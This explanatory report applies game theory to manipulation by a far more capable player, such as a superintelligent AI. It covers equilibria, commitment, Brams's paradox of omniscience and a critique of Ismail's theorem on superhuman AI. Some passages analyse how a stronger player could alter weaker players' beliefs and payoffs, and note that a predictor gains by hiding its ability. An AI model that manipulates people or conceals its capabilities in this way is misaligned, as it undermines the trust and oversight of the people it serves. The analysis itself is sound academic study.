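# Game theory on manipulation by a far more capable player

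## Games, equilibrium and what it means to be more capable

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Economists have used it most, but political scientists, biologists and computer scientists use it too. A player can be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program, as long as it prefers some outcomes to others and acts on those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the subject as the study of how interactions among rational players lead to outcomes that perhaps none of them intended.

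The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes an idealised rational agent who has complete information about the options, foresees perfectly what each would lead to, and can solve whatever optimisation problem picks out the best one. If every player fits that description, none is cleverer than another, and differences in result come from differences in position, such as who holds the better cards.

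One player may understand far more than the rest, as a chess engine does against a person, or as a superintelligent AI would against people. Such a player might do well just by making better choices. It might also influence what the others want, know or believe so that they choose what suits it. How much it can gain this way, and what the weaker players can keep whatever it does, depends largely on the game.

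### The basic concepts

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that express how much a player prefers an outcome. They can reflect concern for others as well as self-interest, and adding the same constant to all of one player's payoffs doesn't change that player's preferences. A strategy is a plan for every situation in which the player might have to choose. A pure strategy specifies one action in each situation, while under a mixed strategy the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. "Always show heads" is a pure strategy, and flipping the coin is a mixed one.

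A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the rest. On a road without traffic rules, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Matching Pennies has exactly one equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

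Much of this report relies on two small games. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver who chooses the row.

| Chicken | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve (for a payoff of 2 instead of 1), and the best response to one who swerves is to go straight (4 instead of 3). So there are two pure equilibria, each with one driver swerving and the other going straight. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver swerves with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p for swerving and 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p for going straight. The two are equal at p = 1/2, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves with probability 1/2. Each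 then gets an average payoff of 2.5, and they crash one time in four.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by testifying.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives each suspect a higher payoff whatever the other does: 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both suspects would prefer mutual cooperation.

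The games look alike but give players different incentives. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, Clifton (2020) separates greed from fear. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed is 5 − 3 = 2 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1. In Chicken, with swerving as cooperation, greed is 4 − 3 = 1 but fear is 1 − 2 = −1, so it is better to yield to a driver who will not. Threats can therefore work in Chicken, because a player who looks certain not to yield gets the other to give way. The same display would never do this in a single prisoner's dilemma.

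A player's security value, or maximin value, is the highest expected payoff the player can guarantee whatever the others do. A strategy that guarantees it is called a maximin strategy. In Chicken, the security value is 2, which a player guarantees by swerving. Randomising does not help, because swerving with probability q and otherwise going straight guarantees only 1 + q. (The lecture notes *Non-Cooperative Games* give a security value of 1 because they use the same game with every payoff one point lower.) In the prisoner's dilemma, the security value is 1, which a player guarantees by defecting.

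### Time, repetition and shared knowledge

When players move in turn, some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose one driver in Chicken chooses first and the second sees the choice. If the second driver threatens to go straight whatever the first does, the threat supports an equilibrium in which the first swerves. But if the first driver went straight anyway, carrying out the threat would leave the second with 1 instead of 2. Subgame perfection rules out such equilibria by requiring that the strategies form an equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. The usual way to find a subgame-perfect equilibrium is backward induction. As *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) explains, this method settles the last moves first, takes them as given and works back in time. Here the second driver will do the opposite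 of the first, so the first goes straight and gets 4, while the second swerves and gets 2.

Repeating a game can sustain cooperation, but not if the players know which round is the last. If two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, backward induction rules out cooperation. Both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and so on back to the first round. Suppose instead that after each round there is a chance δ of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating throughout gives a player 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now gives 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is at least 1/2.

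Many other outcomes are possible. The folk theorem applies when a game repeats forever and players care about their long-run average payoff. It shows that any average payoffs the game can produce are equilibrium payoffs if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In a two-player game, this minimum is the player's security value. For the prisoner's dilemma above, the equilibria therefore include 3, 3 and 1, 1, but also 4⅓, 1, in which one player defects on a cooperating partner in two rounds out of three. A rational partner may accept this, since the alternative is permanent punishment with the same payoff of 1. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach, and a more capable player may be able to choose it.

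Equilibrium reasoning also relies on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to EPFL, the Swiss technical university, David Lewis introduced the concept into the philosophical literature in *Convention* (1969). Driving shows why the higher levels matter. A driver keeps left because she expects oncoming drivers to keep left, and they do so because they expect it of her. If each had read the rule in private, without knowing whether the others had, none of them could rely on it. Game theorists commonly assume that the rules and the players' rationality are common knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* notes that such assumptions are important for justifying the theory's solution concepts.

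### Six ways of being more capable

"More capable" can mean at least six things, and a player may have one advantage without the others.

| Advantage | What the player can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Forecast what another player will choose | A driver in Chicken goes straight only against those who are about to swerve |
| Computation | Work out more of what follows from facts that both players have | A chess engine finds a forced win that its opponent misses |
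| Information | Know facts that the other player lacks | A driver knows that the road is wide enough for both cars |
| Awareness of moves | Conceive of actions that have not occurred to the other player | A driver sends an empty car by remote control |
| Commitment | Bind itself, visibly, to a course of action | A driver throws the steering wheel out of the window |
| Power over payoffs or rules | Change what others receive or what they may do | A driver arranges a fine for the other driver's going straight |

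A person can have all the information needed to answer a question and still lack the computation. In an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person must bet money on a remote digit of π. The definition of π fixes the answer, but calculating it may cost more than the prize. Standard decision theory cannot represent this situation, because it assumes that agents know all the logical consequences of what they know. Awareness is different from both information and computation. A driver who thinks a remote-controlled car is unlikely can still prepare for one a little, but a driver who has never conceived of such a car assigns it no probability, not even a low one, and has nothing to revise until it appears.

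Commitment and power over payoffs depend less on understanding, and a perfectly rational player may lack both. Power over payoffs can still be decisive. If one driver can fine the other 2 points for going straight, swerving becomes the other's better choice whether the first driver swerves (3 against 2) or goes straight (2 against −1). The first driver can then go straight and collect 4.

Clifton expects machine intelligence to change three abilities that matter in strategic interaction: making credible commitments, modeling other agents, and modifying oneself or creating successors. The first two are the advantages of commitment and prediction. Self-modification seems more like a way to gain the other advantages, especially commitment, than a seventh advantage, because a program that can rewrite itself and show others the new code can make a threat that it can no longer take back.

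How much an advantage helps depends on the game. Perfectly predicting the other player's move is useless in a single prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best response to either move. In Chicken, it can help a player win or avoid a crash, because the best move depends on whether the other player swerves.

### What counts as manipulation

One player manipulates another by altering the other's payoffs, information, beliefs or experience to change what the other does, for the manipulator's own benefit. Skilful play takes all of these as given and makes the best use of them. A strong move by a chess engine changes what its opponent does next because it changes the position, but it leaves her aims and her understanding of chess as they were. If the engine instead played badly for several games so that she grew careless and raised the stakes, it would be manipulating her. A rough way to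 separate the two is to hold the weaker player's payoffs, information, beliefs and experience fixed and count whatever the stronger player would still gain as the result of skill.

The line between skilful play and manipulation depends on how one describes the game. A modeller can always treat a bribe or feigned weakness as a move in a larger game, and manipulation then means playing that larger game well. The distinction is still useful because the two call for different defences. Playing better helps against a skilful opponent, but if someone else has shaped a player's beliefs, that player may play perfectly given those beliefs and still lose.

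This sense of "manipulation" is also wider than the everyday one. It requires neither deceit nor harm, so an honest wage offer or a true warning can qualify. Whether the other player ends up worse off is a separate question, which can be answered by comparing her payoff with her security value and with what she would have received if left alone.

### How much room the game leaves

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and there is little to manipulate. John von Neumann proved the central result in 1928. Write p(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies x and y. Then

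max over x of min over y of p(x, y) = min over y of max over x of p(x, y).

The left side is the payoff the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the level to which the second player can hold her. Since they are equal, a player who adopts a maximin strategy gets at least the equilibrium payoff, however clever her opponent, even if she announces her probabilities in advance. In Matching Pennies, a player who flips a fair coin breaks even on average, whatever her opponent knows about her or has told her. *Non-Cooperative Games* shows that, for a game small enough to write out as a table, finding such a strategy is a linear program, a routine kind of optimisation problem.

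The protection fails if the opponent can predict how each coin will land or can change the rules. It guarantees only the value of the game, which may be very low. It also covers only a player who sticks to the strategy. In matching pennies, someone who shows heads 60 percent of the time loses an average of 0.2 pennies a round to an opponent who notices, so an opponent can gain by coaxing her to favor one side.

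A maximin strategy protects a player only if she can find it. Ernst Zermelo argued in 1913 that chess, a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, has a solution in principle, because backward induction would label every position as won, lost or drawn. But the full game tree has around 10¹⁵⁰ nodes. The standard shortcut, which skips branches that good players would never enter, at best reduces the work to roughly the square root of that, or 10⁷⁵, which is still too much for any person or computer. Chess programs instead search some way ahead and estimate the rest. In practice, a person can therefore guarantee herself far less against a strong engine than her theoretical security value. The shortfall comes entirely from limits on computation, since both sides see the whole board. It mostly exposes her to the engine's skill, but it also leaves an opening for traps that exploit her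 particular weaknesses.

Von Neumann's guarantee also holds only for two players. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if you add a third player who absorbs whatever the other two win or lose. Luce and Raiffa (1957) called the theory of games with more than two players, or without strictly opposed interests, "not fully satisfactory" in *Games and Decisions*.

Manipulation is mostly possible in those less settled games, where the players' interests partly coincide. Threats and promises don't work in a zero-sum game. Anything that hurts the opponent helps the threatener, who would be doing it already, and any reward would come out of the giver's own payoff. Messages don't work either, because a player can ignore everything her opponent tells her and still get the value of the game. When both players want exactly the same thing, one may well influence the other, but has no reason to lead her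 to a bad outcome. When their interests only partly coincide, a player has good reason to listen and bargain, and a more capable player can use both to manipulate her.

Even war usually falls between pure conflict and pure common interest. Clifton borrows an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. One would win a war with probability p, and each side loses c by fighting. Their expected payoffs from war are pd − c and (1 − p)d − c, which add up to d − 2c. A lottery for the territory with the same odds would share out the full d. Both countries want to avoid losing the 2c, and a country that threatens war exploits this.

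Playing the maximin strategy is a poor defence in such games. A player who always defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma guarantees herself at least 1 a round but gives up the 3 that mutual cooperation could have brought. In Chicken, a driver who always swerves is sure of at least 2, but an opponent who knows she will swerve can drive straight and get 4, leaving her with only 2.

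## Predicting the other player: when it helps and when it hurts

Foreseeing an opponent's move seems certain to help a player, and in Matching Pennies it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* notes that she wins by choosing accordingly, and that flipping the coin is no defence against someone who can foresee each flip.

A forecast that is always right has the same effect as moving second after seeing the first move, so it helps only as much as moving second does. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, moving second gains nothing. In Chicken, the second mover gets only 2, less than the average of 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium, so a perfect forecast can be worse than none.

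### Brams's superior beings

Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, worked this out in theological terms in the early 1980s. In *Superior Beings If They Exist, How Would We Know?*, first published in 1983, Brams (2007) asks how a being with supernatural powers would act differently from us, and whether we could tell. His article on omniscience and omnipotence had appeared in the journal *Inquiry* a year before the first edition. He later returned to the subject in *Divine Games*, which analyses conflicts between God and people in the Hebrew Bible.

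Brams defines omniscience and omnipotence more narrowly than the words suggest. An omniscient player can predict the opponent's choice of strategy before play begins, but need not know anything else. An omnipotent player can keep moving after the opponent must stop, which matters only in games where players can revise their choices. In a passage from *Divine Games* that the magazine Open quotes, Brams grants that these powers "are not absolute".

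Suppose an omniscient being plays Chicken against a woman who knows it can predict her choice. If she swerves, it will foresee this and go straight, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. If she goes straight, it will foresee that and swerve, because that is its best response, and she gets 4. So she goes straight, and the being swerves to avoid a crash and gets 2. She doesn't need to prove her commitment by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, because the being already knows that she won't turn. Brams calls this disadvantage of omniscience the paradox of omniscience.

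This also happens in games other than Chicken. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two strategies each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, finds six of them, including Chicken, in which the being's foresight and the opponent's awareness of it together guarantee the opponent her best outcome and the being an inferior one. In two other games, the opponent gets only her second-best outcome, which she still ranks higher than the being does, and both would prefer an outcome they can no longer reach. The following game has that structure. The being chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

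| | She chooses A | She chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Being chooses top** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Being chooses bottom** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

If she chooses A, the being foresees it and chooses bottom, which gives it 4 and her 1. She therefore chooses B and the being replies with top, so it gets 2 and she gets 3, instead of 3 and 4. The being would do better if it could promise not to exploit its forecast, but it can't make her believe that.

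### What the paradox needs

The paradox in Chicken depends on her knowing about the prediction. Suppose she doesn't know, and swerves half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. The being goes straight whenever she is about to swerve and swerves whenever she is about to go straight. Both average 3 instead of 2.5, because they never crash.

The paradox also depends on the being's inability to commit itself. If it could bind itself to go straight whatever it foresaw, and she knew this, her best response would be to swerve, and it would get 4. It could instead make a milder commitment, to swerve only if it foresees that she will swerve. She would then get 3 for swerving and 1 for going straight, so both would swerve. Either way, the being gains by giving up its freedom to choose how it responds to the forecast, provided that it commits before she does.

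The forecast needn't be perfect to cause trouble in Chicken. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, consider a predictor who is right with a probability p above 1/2. If the predictor acts on its forecast, the other player's expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p for going straight and 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p for swerving, so going straight is better for her whenever p exceeds 1/2. Even a predictor only slightly better than chance therefore gives her reason to go straight, if she knows about its accuracy and expects it to rely on the forecast.

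*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on a decision-theory forum, describes the same reasoning but misnames the game. In it, one player defects because the other will foresee it and give way. A commenter objected that nobody gives way to a defector in a real prisoner's dilemma, and that the game is Chicken. In the real dilemma, prediction can support cooperation, but only if the predictor is committed to acting on it. Suppose one suspect predicts the other's move correctly with probability p, and is committed to cooperating after predicting cooperation and defecting otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating earns the other suspect 3p on average, and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating earns more when p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. For both to cooperate, both must predict this well and keep to the rule, even though each would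 earn more by defecting, whatever they predict. Brams conceded that it may be unreasonable to assume both sides can predict this well, but he thought it plausible for two superpowers watching each other by satellite.

The weaker player may not be able to tell from the being's play that it can predict her. In Chicken, a driver who swerves when the other goes straight might be omniscient or merely cautious. Brams calls this kind of superiority undecidable, and finds that in a significant number of games the being can't improve on the inferior outcome that an ordinary player in its position could also reach. His appendix lists 26 games in which at least one kind of power is effective and 31 in which none is. Undecidability hurts the weaker player in Chicken because she wins only if she knows that the other driver can predict her. A predictor therefore has good reason to hide its ability.

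### Changing the rules to save the predictor

Brams resolved the paradox by changing the rules of the game. In his theory of moves, the players start in one cell of the payoff table and may then take turns switching strategies. Macmillan Learning's textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* explains that play ends when the player whose turn it is stays put, or when play returns to the starting cell. The players receive only the payoffs in the final cell. Each player looks ahead by backward induction and also considers what the opponent would do if that player stayed put.

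When both drivers swerve, each is at 3. If she switches to going straight, that puts her at 4 and the being at 2. The being can then go straight too, which puts both at 1. She then swerves, which puts her at 2 and the being at 4, and the being makes no further switch. She foresees that her switch would end in 2, so she stays at 3. The being reasons the same way. Brams calls an outcome with this kind of stability a nonmyopic equilibrium.

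Now suppose she goes straight from the outset and the being, foreseeing this, swerves. It no longer has to accept 2, because it can switch to going straight and force her to back down. If she sees this coming and is quick enough, she swerves first and they settle at 3 each. Going straight therefore no longer guarantees her 4, though the quicker player has an edge.

An omnipotent being can keep moving through the same cycle until she has to stop, so she stops at the best cell for her among those where it is her turn. When she moves first from mutual swerving, her turns come at mutual swerving and at the crash, so she stops at mutual swerving and gets 3. When the being moves first, her turns come at the two cells where only one player swerves, and she stops at the one that gives her 4. The being therefore does best to let her move first, and it gets 3, more than it got with foresight alone.

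All this assumes that players can pass through a crash without loss. That might be true of a diplomatic crisis in which both sides can still back down, but not of two cars driving at each other. Brams identifies a second paradox, in six games, that the extra moves may not resolve.

The philosopher Jeff Jordan argues in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games", in which each player chooses once and the choices settle the outcome. He adds that other divine properties besides omniscience can be strategic liabilities in these games. But omniscience can also be an asset. When players all try to maximise one another's outcomes, they can make everyone worse off, like two people who each wait for the other to go through a door. Jordan holds that an omniscient player could not get caught in this way.

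Jordan and Brams disagree less than they seem to. The theory of moves solves a different game from the one that produces the paradox, and its solution is relevant only if players can take back their choices. If they can't, a predictor who is unable to commit still faces the paradox.

### Ismail's impossibility theorem

The weaker player may also be able to predict the stronger one. Mehmet Ismail of King's College London claimed to prove in *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022) that no "superhuman" AI can exist if a human can read the machine's strategy and choose the best response to it, and the machine can't predict her. He revised the argument in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, and *Mathematical Social Sciences* published the final version in 2024.

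Ismail compares a human and a machine over a repeated contest in which they swap roles, so that neither benefits from having the better role. One player outperforms the other if it earns strictly more, however many times they repeat the contest. Ismail's theorem is that the following premises contradict one another.

| Premise | Manuscript of 2023 | First version, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Machine | The machine outperforms the human in some game, she outperforms it in none, and in every game it could earn at least what people earn on average | Experts judge whether the machine's strategy is below average; otherwise the same |
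| Access to Machine's Strategy | The human can take the machine's strategy as given at any point in any game | She may read and copy its source code |
| Rationality | She best-responds to that strategy | The same |
| Strategic Unpredictability | She is always free to do something other than what the machine predicts | "Freedom of the Mind": the machine may not digitally clone her brain |

Ismail's policy advice also changed. In 2022 he wanted strict regulation of digital brain cloning and called for wide, if not public, access to research on superhuman AI. In 2023 he recommended controlling access to specific human data and letting selected researchers see the machine's workings. The abstract of the published version keeps the four premises but omits the advice.

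The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the total payoff grows. With six decisions, stopping at each point gives these payoffs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | First | Second | First | Second | First | Second | |
| **First player gets** | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| **Second player gets** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

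At decision 6 the second player prefers 8 to 7 and stops. Knowing this, the first player stops at decision 5, taking 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies at each earlier decision, so backward induction ends the game at the start, with payoffs of 2 and 1. People do much better than this in experiments. Ismail cites a review of centipede experiments by Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016), in which the lowest average stopping point for games of this type was 40% of the way through.

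A machine that follows backward induction earns less than people do, so it isn't superhuman. Ismail extends this to any machine that stops at the first decision with a probability above 0.75, since in a long enough game even perfect cooperation afterwards couldn't raise its average to the human level. A superhuman machine must therefore continue at the first decision at least a quarter of the time. But the human reads its strategy and stops one decision before it would. If the machine would stop at decision 5, she stops at decision 4 and gets 6 while the machine gets 3. If they swap roles and the machine would stop at decision 4, she stops at decision 3 and gets 4 while the machine gets 3. She outperforms the machine, which contradicts the premise that nobody can.

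Ismail also argues that any three of the premises are consistent. For example, if the human can't see the machine's strategy, she has to respond to a guess about it that may be wrong.

### Does the proof work?

Ismail's figure for average human earnings, above 0.8m − 0.5 in a game with m decisions, needs correcting. In the payoff table, stopping at decision n gives the two players an average of n + 0.5, so stopping 0.4 of the way through gives 0.4m + 0.5. With six decisions, that is 2.9, not 4.3. The argument about the first decision then needs a game with more than ten decisions instead of at least six. Longer centipede games are easy to write down, so the error matters little to the argument.

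Randomisation is a more serious problem for Ismail's claim that a human who best-responds will earn more than the machine, unless the machine is very likely to stop at the start. The claim is true of a machine whose every move is fixed. But suppose the machine always continues at decision 1 and stops with probability 0.6 at each of its other decisions. If the human waits another turn, she loses 1 if the machine stops and gains 2 if it doesn't, an average gain of 0.2. She therefore keeps waiting, and the machine usually stops first.

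| | Human's best response | Human's average | Machine's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine decides first** | Wait until decision 6 | 4.28 | 4.64 |
| **Human decides first** | Never stop | 2.31 | 5.06 |

She understands the machine's strategy and responds optimally, but the machine still earns more in both roles. If she cooperated to the end, the machine would average more than 5 in either role, which is above even the uncorrected threshold of 4.3. She is like a Matching Pennies player who knows the odds but can't predict the flip.

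Whether this defeats the theorem depends on the definition of outperforming, which changed between versions. In 2022 Ismail compared the payoffs from the strategies that the players actually use, and on that definition the example breaks the proof. The 2023 definition requires only that a player have some strategy that would earn more than the other's. The human has one, because stopping at her first opportunity gives her 4 to the machine's 1 in one role and 2 to 1 in the other. She doesn't need access to the machine's strategy to do this, and it isn't her best response, which would earn her 6.59 in total instead of 6. It works against any machine that continues at the first decision more than a quarter of the time. On the 2023 definition, then, the Superhuman Machine premise contradicts itself with almost no help from the other premises, and Ismail can't be right that it is consistent with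 any two of them.

Outperforming the other player is a strange measure of capability outside zero-sum games. The machine that gets 3 to the other player's 6 in the centipede game still earns more than the 2 it would get by stopping immediately. It would fail Ismail's test for "superhuman", yet it might forecast and persuade far better than any person. Even if repaired, the theorem would show only that such a machine can't outperform the other player in every possible game.

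### Reading, responding and staying unpredictable

A player who can read a strategy may also be unable to compute a best response to it. Ismail compares access to having a chess engine at hand during a game. Anyone can download a strong engine's code, but few people could work out a winning line by studying it. They would have to run a copy and try replies against it, which takes computing power and works reliably only if the engine plays the same way each time. In the centipede game, the calculation is easy once the human has the machine's probabilities, but getting those out of a large program may be hard. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) gives a wider exception to Ismail's result, saying that the machine may outperform a human who lacks access to its strategies or doesn't understand them.

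Access to the machine's code can even hurt her, because it puts her in the position of Brams's omniscient being. If the two play Chicken and the machine is programmed to go straight whatever happens, she reads the code, swerves and gets 2 while the machine gets 4. She would have done better if the machine had known that she could not read its code.

Strategic Unpredictability is hard to reconcile with the other premises about the human. If she always best-responds to a strategy she can read, a machine that knows this can calculate her reply just as she does. When there is only one best reply, she can surprise the machine only by accepting a lower payoff. Ismail considers the premise mild, since someone with access to the machine's program can always depart from what it assumes about her. Philosophers have defended similar claims for decades, and Scriven (1965) offered a formal argument about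 the limits of predicting human behaviour. Ismail also suggests that if the brain works on quantum principles, the theorem that unknown quantum states cannot be copied would make the premise harder to violate. But a predictor doesn't need a copy of anyone's brain, because a forecast only a little better than chance can already change what both players should do, as the calculation for Chicken showed.

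Evidence about how people play also casts doubt on Rationality. Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi note that human decisions often diverge from game-theoretic predictions. They propose that optimal play in repeated competition requires people to move from learning which actions worked to forming beliefs about the opponent. This shift is demanding, and some people may not make it. A player who keeps choosing what has worked leaves a pattern that a machine can use. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov and Ratliff, 2025) reports that three learning algorithms, tested against human subjects in games that weren't zero-sum, let the machine select which of several equilibria the two sides reached.

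## Committing first

Brams's omniscient being loses at Chicken because it can't bind itself. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed the advantage of committing first in a market with two firms. Suppose the price is 12 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing. If both firms choose their output at the same time, each produces 4 in equilibrium, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm instead commits to producing 6 before the other decides, the other's best response is to produce 3. The price falls to 3, and the first firm earns 18 and the second 9.

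If the second firm produces 3, the first firm could earn 20.25 by breaking its commitment and cutting production to 4.5. But if the second firm expected the cut, it would produce more than 3, and the first firm's advantage would shrink. In game theory, the leader is the player who commits, and the follower is the player who observes the commitment and best-responds to it. The leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can obtain by committing, including to a randomised strategy.

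### Committing to odds

*Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), by the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, uses what is now the standard example. The row player is the leader, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Row plays Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Row gets more from Up than from Down, whatever Column does. So without commitment, Row plays Up, Column's best response is Left, and Row gets 2. If Row commits to Down, Column's best response is Right, and Row gets 3.

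Row can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If it plays Up with probability p, Column expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so she is willing to play Right as long as p is at most 1/2. When she does, Row expects 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which reaches 3.5 at p = 1/2. But Column is indifferent at that point, so Row gets 3.5 only if she breaks the tie in its favour. If Row instead plays Up 49 percent of the time, Right is strictly better for Column, and Row expects 3.49.

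Column must know the odds of the draw but not its outcome. If she sees the outcome before choosing, she plays Left against Up and Right against Down, and Row averages only 2.5.

The even mix leaves Column with 0.5, down from the 1 she gets without commitment. It can't leave her with less, because 0.5 is her security value. Any follower who knows the leader's strategy and best-responds to it gets at least her security value, because a best response does at least as well as her maximin strategy.

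Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that in generic games, roughly those without coincidental ties between payoffs, the leader gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. The leader can commit to its equilibrium strategy, to which the follower's equilibrium strategy is already a best response. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each player its own action, and neither gains by disobeying. Each recommendation to the follower implies odds on the leader's action, and obeying is a best response to those odds. The leader's expected payoff is an average over the follower's possible recommendations, so the leader can do at least as well by committing to the odds implied by the one that is best for the leader.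 Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extended the analysis to games in which any average of two strategies is also a strategy.

The guarantee fails if the leader can commit only to pure strategies. A Matching Pennies player who must commit to heads or to tails loses every round instead of breaking even. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if the leader's optimal commitment in a non-degenerate two-player game is a pure strategy, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's best response. In Chicken, for example, the leader's best commitment is to go straight, which brings about the equilibrium it prefers. Row's 3.5, by contrast, is more than it gets in any equilibrium of the game without commitment.

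One could treat commitment to a mixed strategy as an ordinary game whose first move is a choice of probabilities, and solve it by backward induction. Conitzer, in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, accepts the equivalence but argues that mixed commitments still deserve separate study.

### Commitments, threats and promises

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), applied the idea to negotiations. In its main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher doesn't help, because the seller knows that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer changes what the seller believes without deceiving anyone,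 because the bet makes the new belief true.

Intelligence is not always an advantage in this kind of bargaining. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and that a threat of mutual destruction won't deter someone who can't understand it.

The buyer's commitment is unconditional, but some aims require a conditional one. The following game has the structure of one of Schelling's examples, with numbers added. North's payoff comes first.

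| | East holds back | East strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **North stays put** | 2, 4 | 1, 0 |
| **North moves in** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |

East wants North to stay put. If East commits to holding back, North moves in and East gets 2. If East commits to striking whatever happens, North stays put but East gets 0. East gets 4 only by committing to strike if North moves in and to hold back otherwise. This commitment is a threat because East binds itself to a response it would rather not carry out. Striking after North has moved in would reduce East's payoff from 2 to 1.

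A promise binds a player not to do something that would later benefit it. Suppose the suspects in a prisoner's dilemma choose in turn. Without a promise, both defect and each gets 1. If the second can promise to answer cooperation with cooperation, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both cooperate and each gets 3. Schelling pointed out that a corporation's legal "right" to be sued is valuable because nobody would lend to a company that no court could hold to its debts. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would swear not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

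A player never has to carry out a successful threat but does have to keep a successful promise. Threats can therefore be out of all proportion to what is at stake, provided that the other player believes them. Extortion needs both a threat and a promise, because the victim must believe that harm will follow if she refuses and that it won't if she pays. A leader can also add to a commitment by promising payments that depend on the outcome, as in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024).

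### Whether the follower can see the commitment

Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that the leader's advantage disappears if the follower has even a slight chance of misperceiving what the leader has done. His argument also applies to Conitzer and Sandholm's game. Suppose Row chooses Up or Down, and Column then gets a report of that choice that is wrong 1 percent of the time. In an equilibrium where Row always plays Down, Column would be certain of Down before reading the report, so she would treat any report of Up as an error and still play Right. But Row would then do better by switching to Up and getting 4. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is therefore Up and Left, the same as if Row could not commit.

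Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. In the same example, suppose Row plays Down 99 percent of the time. A report of Up is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so Column is indifferent between Left and Right when she receives one. She always answers a report of Down with Right, and answers a report of Up with Left about 51 percent of the time. This makes Row indifferent between Up and Down, so neither player gains by changing strategy. Row averages 2.99, almost the 3 it would get if Column could see its choice perfectly. Van Damme and Hurkens also built a theory for selecting among equilibria from earlier work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, and showed that it picks the equilibrium close to Stackelberg's outcome.

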